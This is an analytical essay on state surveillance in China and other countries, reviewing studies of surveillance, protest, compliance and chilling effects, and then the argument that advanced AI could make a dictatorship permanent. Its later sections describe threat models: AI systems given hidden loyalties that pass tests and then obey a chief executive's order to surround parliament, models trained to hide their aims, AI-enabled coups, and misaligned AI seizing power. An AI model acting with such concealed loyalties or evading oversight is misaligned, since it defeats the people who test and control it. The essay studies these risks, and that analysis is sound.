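Brussee's "thin air" is still an exaggeration because, as Genicot points out, European authorities and companies do score people. A ban based on a mistaken idea of China could protect Europeans from scoring at home. It also helps the mistake persist, since lawyers have to explain what the ban is for. In July 2025 the Dutch law firm Holla was still explaining it by describing a system that gives people points for their income, contracts and general behaviour, and it gave China as the example.

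## What surveillance does to protest and obedience

Polls and survey experiments can show what people think of surveillance, but not whether it stops them from protesting. That effect is hard to measure because governments watch most closely where they expect unrest. Cities with a lot of police technology may therefore also have a lot of protests, and a simple comparison between cities would make the technology look ineffective even if it deters protest. Researchers have to separate the effect of surveillance on protest from the effect of expected protest on surveillance, for example by using a project that started earlier in some counties than in others. The two most detailed studies use Chinese data that ends in 2020 or earlier, so they cover police databases, cameras and face recognition but not large language models.

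### Why better information could mean more arrests and less welfare

Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) starts from the problem that dictators can't tell their few committed opponents from the many people who are merely unhappy, because people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them.

In Xu's theory, a successful protest needs committed opponents to organise it and merely unhappy people to turn out in large numbers. A government can keep the merely unhappy at home by paying for better services for everybody, which doesn't require knowing anyone's opinions. Committed opponents cost much more to win over, and they may take the money and protest anyway. Arresting them is cheaper, but the police have to know who they are.

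Some invented figures show how information affects the choice. Suppose a county has 20 people who could organise a serious protest. An arrest costs 50,000 yuan, and enough extra welfare to keep everybody else content costs 10 million yuan a year. If only one arrest in twenty catches an organiser, the police need 400 arrests, which cost 20 million yuan, so welfare is cheaper. If a new database raises the rate to one in two, they need 40 arrests, which cost 2 million. (This leaves out the anger that wrongful arrests cause, which makes careless policing more expensive still.)

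Xu therefore expected surveillance to increase arrests of selected opponents and to reduce spending on benefits that go to everyone. Other scholars had argued, more hopefully, that dictators use better information to learn what people want and adjust their policies. Xu accepts that this can happen, but thinks a government that can identify its opponents has less need to please the rest. The theory is meant for stable dictatorships that don't have oil money or similar income to buy support with.

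### The Golden Shield, county by county

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance project that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The police began with population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and identity card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a petitioner on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the trip. In the late 2000s the ministry added street cameras.

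Counties got these systems at different times. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, for their work on the databases. Xu inferred that these prefectures had finished by 2005, before the other 280 or so. He then compared changes in security spending between their counties and the rest, a method called difference-in-differences. If spending had risen by 30% in the early counties and 20% in the others, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. The method accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as in wealth, but assumes that spending would have grown at the same rate in both groups if neither had the systems.

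Xu studied arrests using the rollout of street cameras, which reached 660 pilot counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012. He counted 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database kept by a US congressional commission. The table gives the main results for both parts of the project.

| Outcome | System | Estimated difference per county |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | Databases | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
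| Welfare spending | Databases | About 31 million yuan a year lower |
| Spending on agriculture | Databases | About 10 million yuan a year lower |
| Political arrests | Cameras | About 0.1 a year higher |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain output | Cameras | 4.7% lower |

The range for security spending comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions, so the true figure probably lies between their estimates. The budgets leave out the Golden Shield, which the central government mostly paid for, so the increase isn't just the cost of the new equipment.

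The average county had 0.13 recorded political arrests a year, so an extra 0.1 nearly doubles the number. In absolute terms, that is just one more arrest per county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The real effect on people's lives could be much larger, because the database contains only cases that human rights groups heard about and leaves out the warnings and home visits that make up much of China's preventive repression.

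The evidence that surveillance reduced benefits for ordinary people is weaker. Welfare spending grew in the early counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. The cameras had no clear effect on the number of welfare centres or school pupils. Xu treats farm output as a sign of how much help a county gives its farmers, but output would also lag if the pilot counties were losing farmland to new suburbs. He adjusted for differences in population, land area and industry, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

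Xu's evidence has other weaknesses. The spending data ends in 2007, only two years after the early counties finished their databases. A police department that wins an award may also be ambitious enough to have got a bigger budget anyway, though Xu found no sign that the two groups were already diverging.

By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer arresting more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already locked up most of the dissidents, or that the remaining ones had learned to hide, but the data don't show which. Locking up most dissidents would help a government secure lasting control, but those who had learned to hide could still threaten it.

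### Using the weather to test face recognition

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether face recognition reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news coverage. They also searched nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from face recognition firms.

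Local police tended to buy face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it. This means a simple comparison would find more unrest where there was more face recognition.

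The researchers addressed this problem by using the weather. Suppose workers in two similar cities are angry about unpaid wages, and protests are breaking out around the country. The weather that week makes a gathering more likely in one city than in the other. Neither the workers nor the police chose the weather, so the difference in unrest it creates is due to chance. With data from enough cities and weeks, researchers can estimate how strongly the weather affects unrest, then check whether the effect is weaker where the police own more face recognition. If it is, the technology may be preventing protests.

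Rain can keep marchers at home, but extreme weather can also cause hardship that people protest about, or make it harder for the police to respond. Beraja and colleagues therefore didn't assume that good weather leads to more protest. They gave a computer 18 weather measurements and had it select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather by itself predicted little, and the strongest predictor was thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China.

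Weather that normally brings unrest produced roughly a quarter less of it in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more face recognition. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which makes sense because footage of a crowd is of limited use until someone can match faces to names.

The reduction of a quarter applies only to the extra unrest that comes with certain weather. The estimate is also fairly uncertain, because in two of the four versions of the calculation it met only the looser of the usual standards for ruling out chance. Police purchases of face recognition were not random, even though the weather was. Police who buy a lot of it may also recruit more informants, and the informants could be causing the reduction.

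The researchers checked several such explanations. Face recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result doesn't simply come from modern, well-run local government. Past unrest and police hiring didn't explain it either. But they had no count of informants, and they acknowledge they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

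The unrest data must also miss a great many events, since it contains fewer than four a day for a country of 1.4 billion people. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Censorship could distort the count if the most controlled places also report the least. Beraja and colleagues think this is a minor problem because Chinese censors generally leave news of local unrest alone and other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, give similar totals.

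### Fewer patrols and more software

If AI frees rulers from depending on other people, police should need fewer officers. Beraja and colleagues found some evidence of this. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The fall in hiring was small, at about 0.07 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of contracts, and only marginally significant.

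The gains to the companies were clearer. A firm that won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers, probably in part because police contracts give firms access to huge collections of face images, which they can use to improve products for shops and offices. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that won other government contracts in similar places. This is a large difference, since only about 1% of the firms with such security contracts exported at all.

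"AI-tocracy" refers to a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases improve the technology, and better technology helps the police prevent unrest. If the loop is strong enough, a dictatorship can have both political control and technical progress. Many economists had assumed it must choose between them. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI provides part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, not that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)".

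Surveillance can also strengthen a government by making people safer. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019, relying on the fact that cities with local camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime visible to cameras. Residents of those cities also felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. Some people may therefore stay away from protests because they are content, and researchers can't distinguish them from people who are afraid by counting protests.

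### Obedience that wears off

Most people under surveillance never consider protesting, but they decide every day whether to follow smaller rules. Chen and Zhan studied this kind of obedience in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026). Two Chinese pilot surveillance projects happened to coincide with two national social surveys, which let them compare answers from places with and without the new systems. They also did fieldwork.

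Compliance rose considerably when the surveillance was new. Chen and Zhan think people began to regulate their own behaviour and watch one another without being forced. But the effect faded as people got used to being watched and learned what they could get away with. Adding more surveillance later did not bring back the original increase.

People could learn this from experience. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is monitoring a new camera on his street, and that if so, he has a 20% chance of being caught each time he breaks a minor rule. If he breaks it ten times and nothing happens, he should lower his estimate that anyone is monitoring the camera to about 10%. He won't worry much about a second camera unless somebody gets punished.

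Surveillance probably affects political opposition differently. A person risks little by dropping litter to test a camera, but someone who tests the secret police by calling for a strike may lose their job or go to prison. Fear could therefore last longer where the punishment is severe. Chen and Zhan's result gives reason to doubt that surveillance alone produces lasting obedience, but it doesn't show that people become more willing to challenge the party.

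Human watchers may have effects that machines lack. *Under Watchful Eyes*, an article published by the Social Science Research Council, found that both human and digital surveillance reduced protests in China, but that having more human agents also made citizens less likely to complain. The agents know the people in their area and what worries or frightens them. They also have strong reasons to keep complaints and protests down. Under one ten-point penalty system, an agent loses one point for failing to visit people on a watch list regularly, but two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

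People resent human surveillance more than digital surveillance. In an experiment, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different descriptions of how the state watches people. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged students from taking part in politics, but digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and to their view of the regime. This may help explain why governments that would never have built an organisation like the Stasi are willing to buy cameras. Unlike cameras, however, human agents can settle disputes before they grow.

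### Staying silent in other countries

Surveillance can also stop people from doing legal things, such as reading about terrorism or criticising a minister. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is harder to measure than protest, because there is no record of the opinions people decide not to express.

One way to detect self-censorship is to remind some people that the state may be watching and see whether they say less. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Hundreds of people had died and thousands had been arrested during mass protests there in January 2022. Before answering questions about politics, some participants read that the government might be able to see what they did online, and others read that encryption would protect their answers.

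The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was larger for domestic politics (4.2 points) than for international affairs, and much larger among people who followed foreign media (6.1 points) than among those who didn't (0.9). Karpa attributes the latter gap to well-informed people having a better idea of which subjects are dangerous. Polls in such countries may therefore miss the opinions of the people who know most about politics, and make the government look more popular than it is.

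The promise of encryption made no difference. Perhaps participants didn't believe it, which would be reasonable in a country that once tried to make internet users install a certificate that could decrypt their traffic. The experiment may also underestimate the effect of surveillance, because everyone in it already lived under surveillance. Those who got no reminder may have been holding back as well, and the most frightened people probably never clicked on the survey's advertisement.

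Russian authorities sometimes go beyond intimidation and detain people before they can protest. In *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, Masri describes Andrey Chernyshov, a Moscow bank employee whom police stopped in a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest. They told him the metro's face recognition system had flagged him because of his political activism. About a week earlier, he had stood alone in a square with a home-made poster calling for peace. The police released him after a few hours but detained him again the same day. This is a clear example of preventive repression using AI, although we can't tell from one case how many Russians now stay away from protests.

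Democracies provide evidence of chilling too. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney recalls realising that he could study the effects as they happened, without a laboratory experiment. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) notes that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly after the revelations. The surveillance itself hadn't changed that month, so if the revelations caused the fall, they did so by making people aware of the surveillance. However, Wikipedia's readers live all over the world, and a before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of other events.

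In a more controlled test, Festic, Buchi and colleagues sent 827 people 19 prompts over six weeks, some of which included accounts of how organisations track people's data. Participants felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking for information and revealing things about themselves online just after reading such an account. But those who read more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who read fewer. The effect seems to have been temporary, much like the compliance that Chen and Zhan studied. The experiment measured comfort rather than behaviour, and people often keep doing things online that make them uneasy.

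The effects can be much worse than unease for people the authorities single out. A United Nations study reported by Computer Weekly found more anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress in communities in Chile and Brazil that the authorities had targeted with drones. Many residents went indoors when they heard one overhead.

These findings are relevant to American law. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians because it considered a chilling effect from the mere existence of a programme too speculative. *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (Eddington, 2026) argues that the evidence is now sufficient to reject that view. The studies make it hard to call chilling effects imaginary, but they measure averages across hundreds or thousands of people, and a plaintiff still has to show that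 a particular programme harmed them.

### The protests of November 2022

China's protests against COVID lockdowns are the best recent test of whether dense surveillance can prevent a national movement. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents or delayed the fire engines, but officials denied this. Within days, people protested in Urumqi, Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. Some held up blank sheets of paper, and a few in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign.

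The protesters did this in some of the most heavily watched cities in the world, after the state had spent nearly three years tracking almost everybody's movements through health codes. The protests hardly needed organisers, whom the police look for. Lockdowns had given hundreds of millions of people the same grievance, and the fire gave them a reason to act on it at the same time. The blank sheets of paper also had no words for censorship software to detect.

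Surveillance can frighten people into silence because they expect a well-informed government to repress more. But Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* shows mathematically that surveillance can also encourage dissent when people have access to public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate. This may have happened in November 2022, but nothing proves it did.

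Police then filled the streets, most of the gatherings ended within about a week, and the tracing and home visits followed.

On 7 December the government abandoned most of its lockdown rules. The protests probably hastened the decision, but it is impossible to say by how much, because the government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading despite the lockdowns, and the economy was suffering. If the protests did matter, they fit poorly with a simple version of Xu's theory, in which a government that can identify its opponents has less need to make concessions. The police identified many of the protesters, and the government still gave the public much of what it wanted.

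### From counties to a regime

The November protests also show a limit of the Chinese statistical studies. Xu's study and the one by Beraja and colleagues compare places during the same period, and their methods deliberately remove anything that affects the whole country at once. This is sensible for measuring what a local system does, but if the Golden Shield had made everyone in China more afraid or angrier, these comparisons would miss it. They would also miss a national crisis like the one in 2022, the kind of event most likely to threaten the party.

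Local comparisons can also overstate how much surveillance reduces protest. If organisers move a protest from a city with face recognition to one without it, face recognition appears to have prevented the protest, although the country has just as many protests as before.

The studies also cover years rather than generations, and the Communist Party held power throughout. Researchers can't calculate surveillance's effect on a regime's chance of falling from a single regime that never fell. Fewer local disputes over wages or land might make the party safer, but they might also make it less safe, because Beijing can learn from local unrest which of its officials are causing trouble. When a county is quiet, Beijing can't tell from that alone whether people are content or afraid.

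Xu suggests that surveillance could also help a regime last by making a dictator less dependent on an army that might seize power itself. A dictator who can stop protests early has less need for soldiers to put them down. This could matter more for the regime's survival than preventing the protests, but Xu leaves it for future research.

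## The argument that AI could make dictatorship permanent

A government that can stop protests early with cameras and databases still needs people to watch the screens and make the arrests. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that advanced AI could take over this work, along with the work of soldiers and officials, and that a dictatorship run this way might never end. The argument has roughly these steps:

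1. Dictatorships have ended in only a few ways.
2. Advanced AI could block all of them.
3. A regime that nothing can end will last indefinitely.
4. So advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

These steps support only the claim that permanent dictatorship is possible. To show that it is likely, someone would also have to show that a ruler will get this kind of AI, want to use it this way, and succeed before anybody can stop them.

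| How dictatorships end | Example | What AI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Popular revolt | Eastern Europe, 1989 | Find organisers early, or put down crowds with armed robots |
| Coup | Dahomey (now Benin), 1967, by 60 soldiers | Give the ruler forces that obey nobody else |
| Enforcers change sides | Romania, 1989 | Replace soldiers, police and officials |
| Death and succession | China after Mao | Pursue the ruler's aims after death, or help the ruler live longer |
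| Economic failure | The late Soviet Union | Keep farms and factories running without willing workers |
| Foreign defeat | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Give the regime a decisive military lead |

Economic failure may not belong on this list. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks poverty threatened these regimes mainly because their officials could see that people in other countries lived better.

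### Replacing the people a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a ruler's dependence on other people spreads power through society, because people can refuse orders. In 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him.

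AI workers could end a dictator's dependence on human cooperation if their developers trained them to obey the dictator. If AI could also run the country's farms, factories and power stations, a general strike would no longer hurt the government. The dictator could eventually replace even the allies who had helped them win power.

These workers could be very numerous. Davidson and colleagues use one estimate that the largest AI company could perform about 10^23 calculations a second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and 10 billion AI workers, day and night. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so no single figure within it is reliable.

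*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers an extreme case in which one loyal AI constantly watches each person. At the time, renting computing power roughly equal to a brain's cost about $10 an hour, or almost $90,000 a year for each person watched. The paper cites estimates that the price of computing falls between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade, so ten years later the annual cost per person would be between $300 and $15,000. Excluding cameras and microphones, watching China's 1.4 billion people would then cost between $410 billion and $20 trillion a year, or from about 2% to roughly all of the Chinese economy.

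A regime might need much less surveillance than that. If its AI soldiers and officials were truly loyal, public opinion could not bring it down. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival force or escaping into space. Although nobody could ever remove the ruler, such a dictatorship could let people say whatever they liked, and ordinary life under it might be freer than in China today.

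### Seizing power

AI that helps a ruler keep power could also help someone else seize it, even in a democracy. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some by tiny forces, such as the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Established democracies have rarely had coups, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Military robots would serve whatever people or institutions their makers designed them to serve.

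A head of state could demand robots that put the commander-in-chief's orders above the law. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack into the army's systems or plan a political campaign.

The hardest threat to detect is a secret loyalty. Suppose an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI. Its chief executive tells these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. Years later, the army buys robots that one of the later models designed. The robots pass every test and serve normally until the chief executive orders them to surround parliament. By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues described that deception as basic and easy to discover.

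They recommend having independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A leader who was already close to seizing power could remove some of these protections, so governments would need to adopt them early.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a newer essay named after an Anthropic model, describes a danger that doesn't require robot soldiers. As other companies' models, and eventually models anyone can download, gain hacking skills, a smaller group could disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. This is more plausible in the near future, but disrupting a government for a day is much easier than ruling a country afterwards. *Here Are The Pathways* finds the general threat of AI-enabled coups convincing but says there has been little empirical work on it.

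The second step of the argument is also weaker if AI could enable coups. Davidson and colleagues think AI could help someone overthrow an autocratic government as well as a democratic one. A dictator who replaces the army with robots no longer has to fear the generals but must trust whoever built the robots, so AI could block the old ways of removing a dictator while creating a new way. The public might not benefit, since such a coup would most likely produce another dictator.

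### Succession and unchanging goals

Caplan thinks better surveillance would make dissent easier to find but is unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union could keep its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, who could rise to the top when a leader died. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's programme. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his modest reforms, and the country broke up six years later. Caplan believes it could have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners.

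Caplan therefore worried less about cameras than about technologies that could solve the problem of succession. Brain scans might expose sceptics, genetic screening might keep independent thinkers out of the party, and longer lives might make successors unnecessary. But ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite. Presumably most dictators lose power in other ways before old age matters. Ageing could still be the main threat left to a ruler who had already made coups and revolts impossible.

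Finnveden and colleagues propose a more complete solution, in which AI systems preserve a ruler's goals and carry them out. They mention the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god except Aten, the sun disc. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments. With artificial general intelligence, Akhenaten could have tried something like this:

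1. Train an AI on everything he believed, or copy his brain, so that people could ask it about situations he had never considered. Written instructions can't answer new questions.
2. Store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to keep the data intact, so that only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all.
3. Give the work of governing to other AI systems, reset them often to versions that had passed tests, and have them supervise one another.
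4. For hard decisions, start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and let them discuss the question and vote.

Voting among copies protects well against random errors. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of having drifted from the original goals, the chance that a majority have drifted is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

But voting doesn't help if all the copies drift in the same direction. A good argument against sun worship, for example, might persuade them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having less-informed copies check the others' conclusions and keeping the AI away from troublesome arguments. As a last resort, the regime could stop all philosophical inquiry and even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could probably prevent nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but admit that they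 can't identify every possible cause.

### Rivals abroad

Caplan thought totalitarian states faced a dilemma. If they stay open to the world, their future leaders find out that people elsewhere are richer and happier. If they close themselves off, they fall behind, and other countries may eventually be able to overthrow them with little effort. He feared a world government because it would have no outside world to compare itself with or fall behind.

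Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government.

The other versions also depend on the regime having no strong rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume a regime that nobody can match economically or militarily. Davidson and colleagues note that other states could stop coup leaders who controlled only one state from making their rule permanent, although countries might lock in treaties not to interfere with one another. For this reason, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats dominating much of the world as a separate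 step between the rise of a totalitarian regime and its entrenchment. Even the British Empire at its peak had only about a quarter of the world's land and people.

Researchers disagree about whether AI could let one country subdue the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might make this possible. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly.

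Davidson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reply. They cite a 40% chance that, once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in four months. A rival four months behind would then be using very outdated AI. But they also report that the computing power needed to match a given model falls about threefold every year, which helps rivals catch up. The leader would have to turn its lead into military dominance before they did.

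In a Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack consider whether the United States might dominate the world by locking its rivals out of space. It could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying. The country with the best chance of dominating the world may therefore be a democracy, and a coup there could have much worse consequences than one in a weaker dictatorship.

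80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at under 1% over roughly the next century. It also guesses that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench their rule would have a 5% chance of success, partly because the rest of the world would resist. Caplan's overall estimate is 5% over a thousand years, or about 0.5% a century if the risk is spread evenly, which is similar to 80,000 Hours' overall estimate. Both are educated guesses, and their similarity is only weak evidence that they are right, especially since 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's figure.

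### How safe a regime would have to be

Suppose a dictatorship has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. It has a 54% chance of surviving 20 years (0.97^20) and a 5% chance of surviving a century. If AI halves the yearly risk to 1.5%, its chance of surviving a century rises to 22%. A century of dictatorship would be terrible for three or four generations, but the regime would still have only about a one in four million chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting that long, its yearly risk of collapse would have to fall about fortyfold, from 3% to the 0.07% mentioned earlier.

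The 3% annual chance of a regime ending is invented, but it implies an average life of 33 years, which fits the best-known cases reasonably well. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for 12 and the Soviet communists held power for 74. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years. At 3% a year, about one regime in ten would last as long as the Soviet Union, so a few dictatorships would be long-lived even if none were permanent. A proper estimate would need the lifespans of a large sample of dictatorships, not just famous ones.

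The argument also depends on whether totalitarian rule has to survive or only authoritarian rule. China's Communist Party has governed for 77 years, but Caplan considers the country authoritarian rather than totalitarian since Deng's reforms, which would limit its totalitarian period to about 30 years. Ordinary authoritarian rule has been much more durable, and he thinks this is partly because authoritarian countries can be fairly prosperous and have less to fear from contact with the outside world.

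The argument works only if AI blocks every way a dictatorship can end. Suppose the 3% risk consists of 1.2% from coups (including those in which enforcers change sides), 0.8% from succession, 0.5% from revolt, 0.4% from foreign powers and 0.1% from everything else. The table shows what happens as AI removes these risks one after another.

| Risks removed so far | Yearly risk left | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
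|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 5% | Almost none |
| Revolt | 2.5% | 8% | Almost none |
| Revolt and coups | 1.3% | 27% | About 1 in 480,000 |
| Revolt, coups and succession | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| All except "everything else" | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Surveillance most directly helps a regime stop revolts, but stopping revolts barely changes the result. Even a regime whose only remaining risk was a 0.1% chance each year of falling for unexplained reasons would probably fall within a thousand years.

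These calculations use a constant yearly risk, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to make itself more secure. If the yearly risk began at 1% and halved every century, the regime would have about a 13% chance of never falling. A regime could therefore achieve lock-in without perfect control at the start, but it would have to keep becoming more secure for centuries, which no past dictatorship has done.

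### What part China plays

None of these four arguments about permanent dictatorship depends on a citizen score. Caplan's chapter came out six years before China's social credit outline, and his Chinese evidence is about Mao and Deng. Finnveden and colleagues note that China governs nearly a fifth of the world's population, which suggests that a world government could handle the administration. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, China appears mainly as a military competitor that might push the United States into automating its forces too quickly, and as a country that might one day lead in AI. The Chinese examples in 80,000 Hours' overview include Mao's famine and emperors who took immortality potions.

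The myth still appears in related research. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives China's social credit system as an example of AI mass surveillance that "aggregates and classifies large amounts of data for behavioral scoring". This description is wrong about the national system, though closer to what a few cities did.

The mistake hardly affects the paper's conclusions, because it is in a background section. Sania and colleagues compare six other systems in detail, including American number-plate readers, British face recognition vans, Russia's Sfera and the Xinjiang police platform. They find some of the same problems in democracies and autocracies, such as police using data that other agencies collected for administration, and human reviewers failing to check the software's recommendations.

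They also find that fragmented systems can be dangerous, because responsibility is split among so many organisations that nobody has to answer for the results. The real social credit system, with its dozens of authorities and conflicting rules, is a better example of this than the imaginary one. But the paper is about how AI helps governments behave in authoritarian ways, and that help could be far from enough to make a regime permanent.

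Correcting the myth matters more for estimating how close permanent dictatorship is, because the imagined score makes permanent dictatorship look like a small further step. The Xinjiang platform is a better example for the argument because it actually selected people for detention, although it still depended on large numbers of police.

### Objections and replies

History seems to count against the argument, since every regime that was meant to last forever has failed or is still young. Caplan replies that there are too few cases to show that failure was inevitable. The Soviet bloc's collapse was so interconnected that he treats it as a single case, and he thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. This is a fair point about any one regime, but a permanent dictatorship would have to avoid such mistakes for centuries. Dictators are bad at this because people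 are afraid to give them bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser wouldn't be afraid to report bad news, but a ruler who disliked its honest answers could have it retrained to flatter.

New technology can also help a regime's opponents. Fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. Caplan accepts this but says we can learn little from it about future technology. Photocopiers helped because dissidents could use them as well as officials could. AI may be different if its power depends on enormous numbers of computers, which a government can own and dissidents can't hide. This reply is much weaker if small, cheap models prove nearly as useful as large ones.

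Another objection is that a dictator might be unable to control the AI. Researchers don't yet know how to make advanced systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

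Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, spend as long as it liked on testing, and ban competing systems. But it would have to become dominant first, probably during a race in which nobody had time to test carefully. If the AI did take over, the dictatorship would end, but people would still have no say in how they were governed.

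A more philosophical doubt is whether a dictator could trust copies of himself. In MacAskill's example, Stalin staffs his government with such copies. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy might want its own happiness and power, which could make the copies very dangerous to the original Stalin. They expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control than copied brains, because its designers could leave out such desires.

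Any mind that thinks carefully for long enough may reach similar moral conclusions. If so, a regime that let its AI reflect freely would gradually abandon the dictator's goals, and could preserve them only by banning some kinds of thinking. Finnveden and colleagues accept this possibility and hope that few rulers would choose such a ban, but the dictators most determined to rule forever are probably the most likely to choose it.

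## What has limited surveillance, and whether AI removes the limits

A dictatorship that hoped to last forever would have to overcome the problems that limit surveillance today. Governments have too few people to read everything they collect. Their records often don't match, and their systems flag the wrong people. Their own officials obstruct surveillance, as do courts and companies in some countries. Advanced AI helps with some of these problems much more than others.

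### Labour

China's political police depend on millions of informants, and its internet companies were still advertising for human censors in 2025. American agencies also need people to run their searches. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who point out that using a program to monitor text messages requires no wages. The computing does cost money, but surprisingly little.

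Users of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent 45 billion messages a day in 2018, according to Caixin Global's *WeChat is forming uncannily detailed picture of users based on app activity* (2019). Ge's *China's Internet Industry* (2019) put the number of active users at nearly 1.1 billion.

Companies charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that may be a word or part of one. A Chinese character is about 0.6 tokens, according to DeepSeek's *Token 用量计算*. *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016) found that messages on a dating app averaged 11.4 words, and 11 English words take roughly 20 characters in Chinese. If we assume the average message has 20 characters, it uses 12 tokens, or about 20 with the sender's name and the time.

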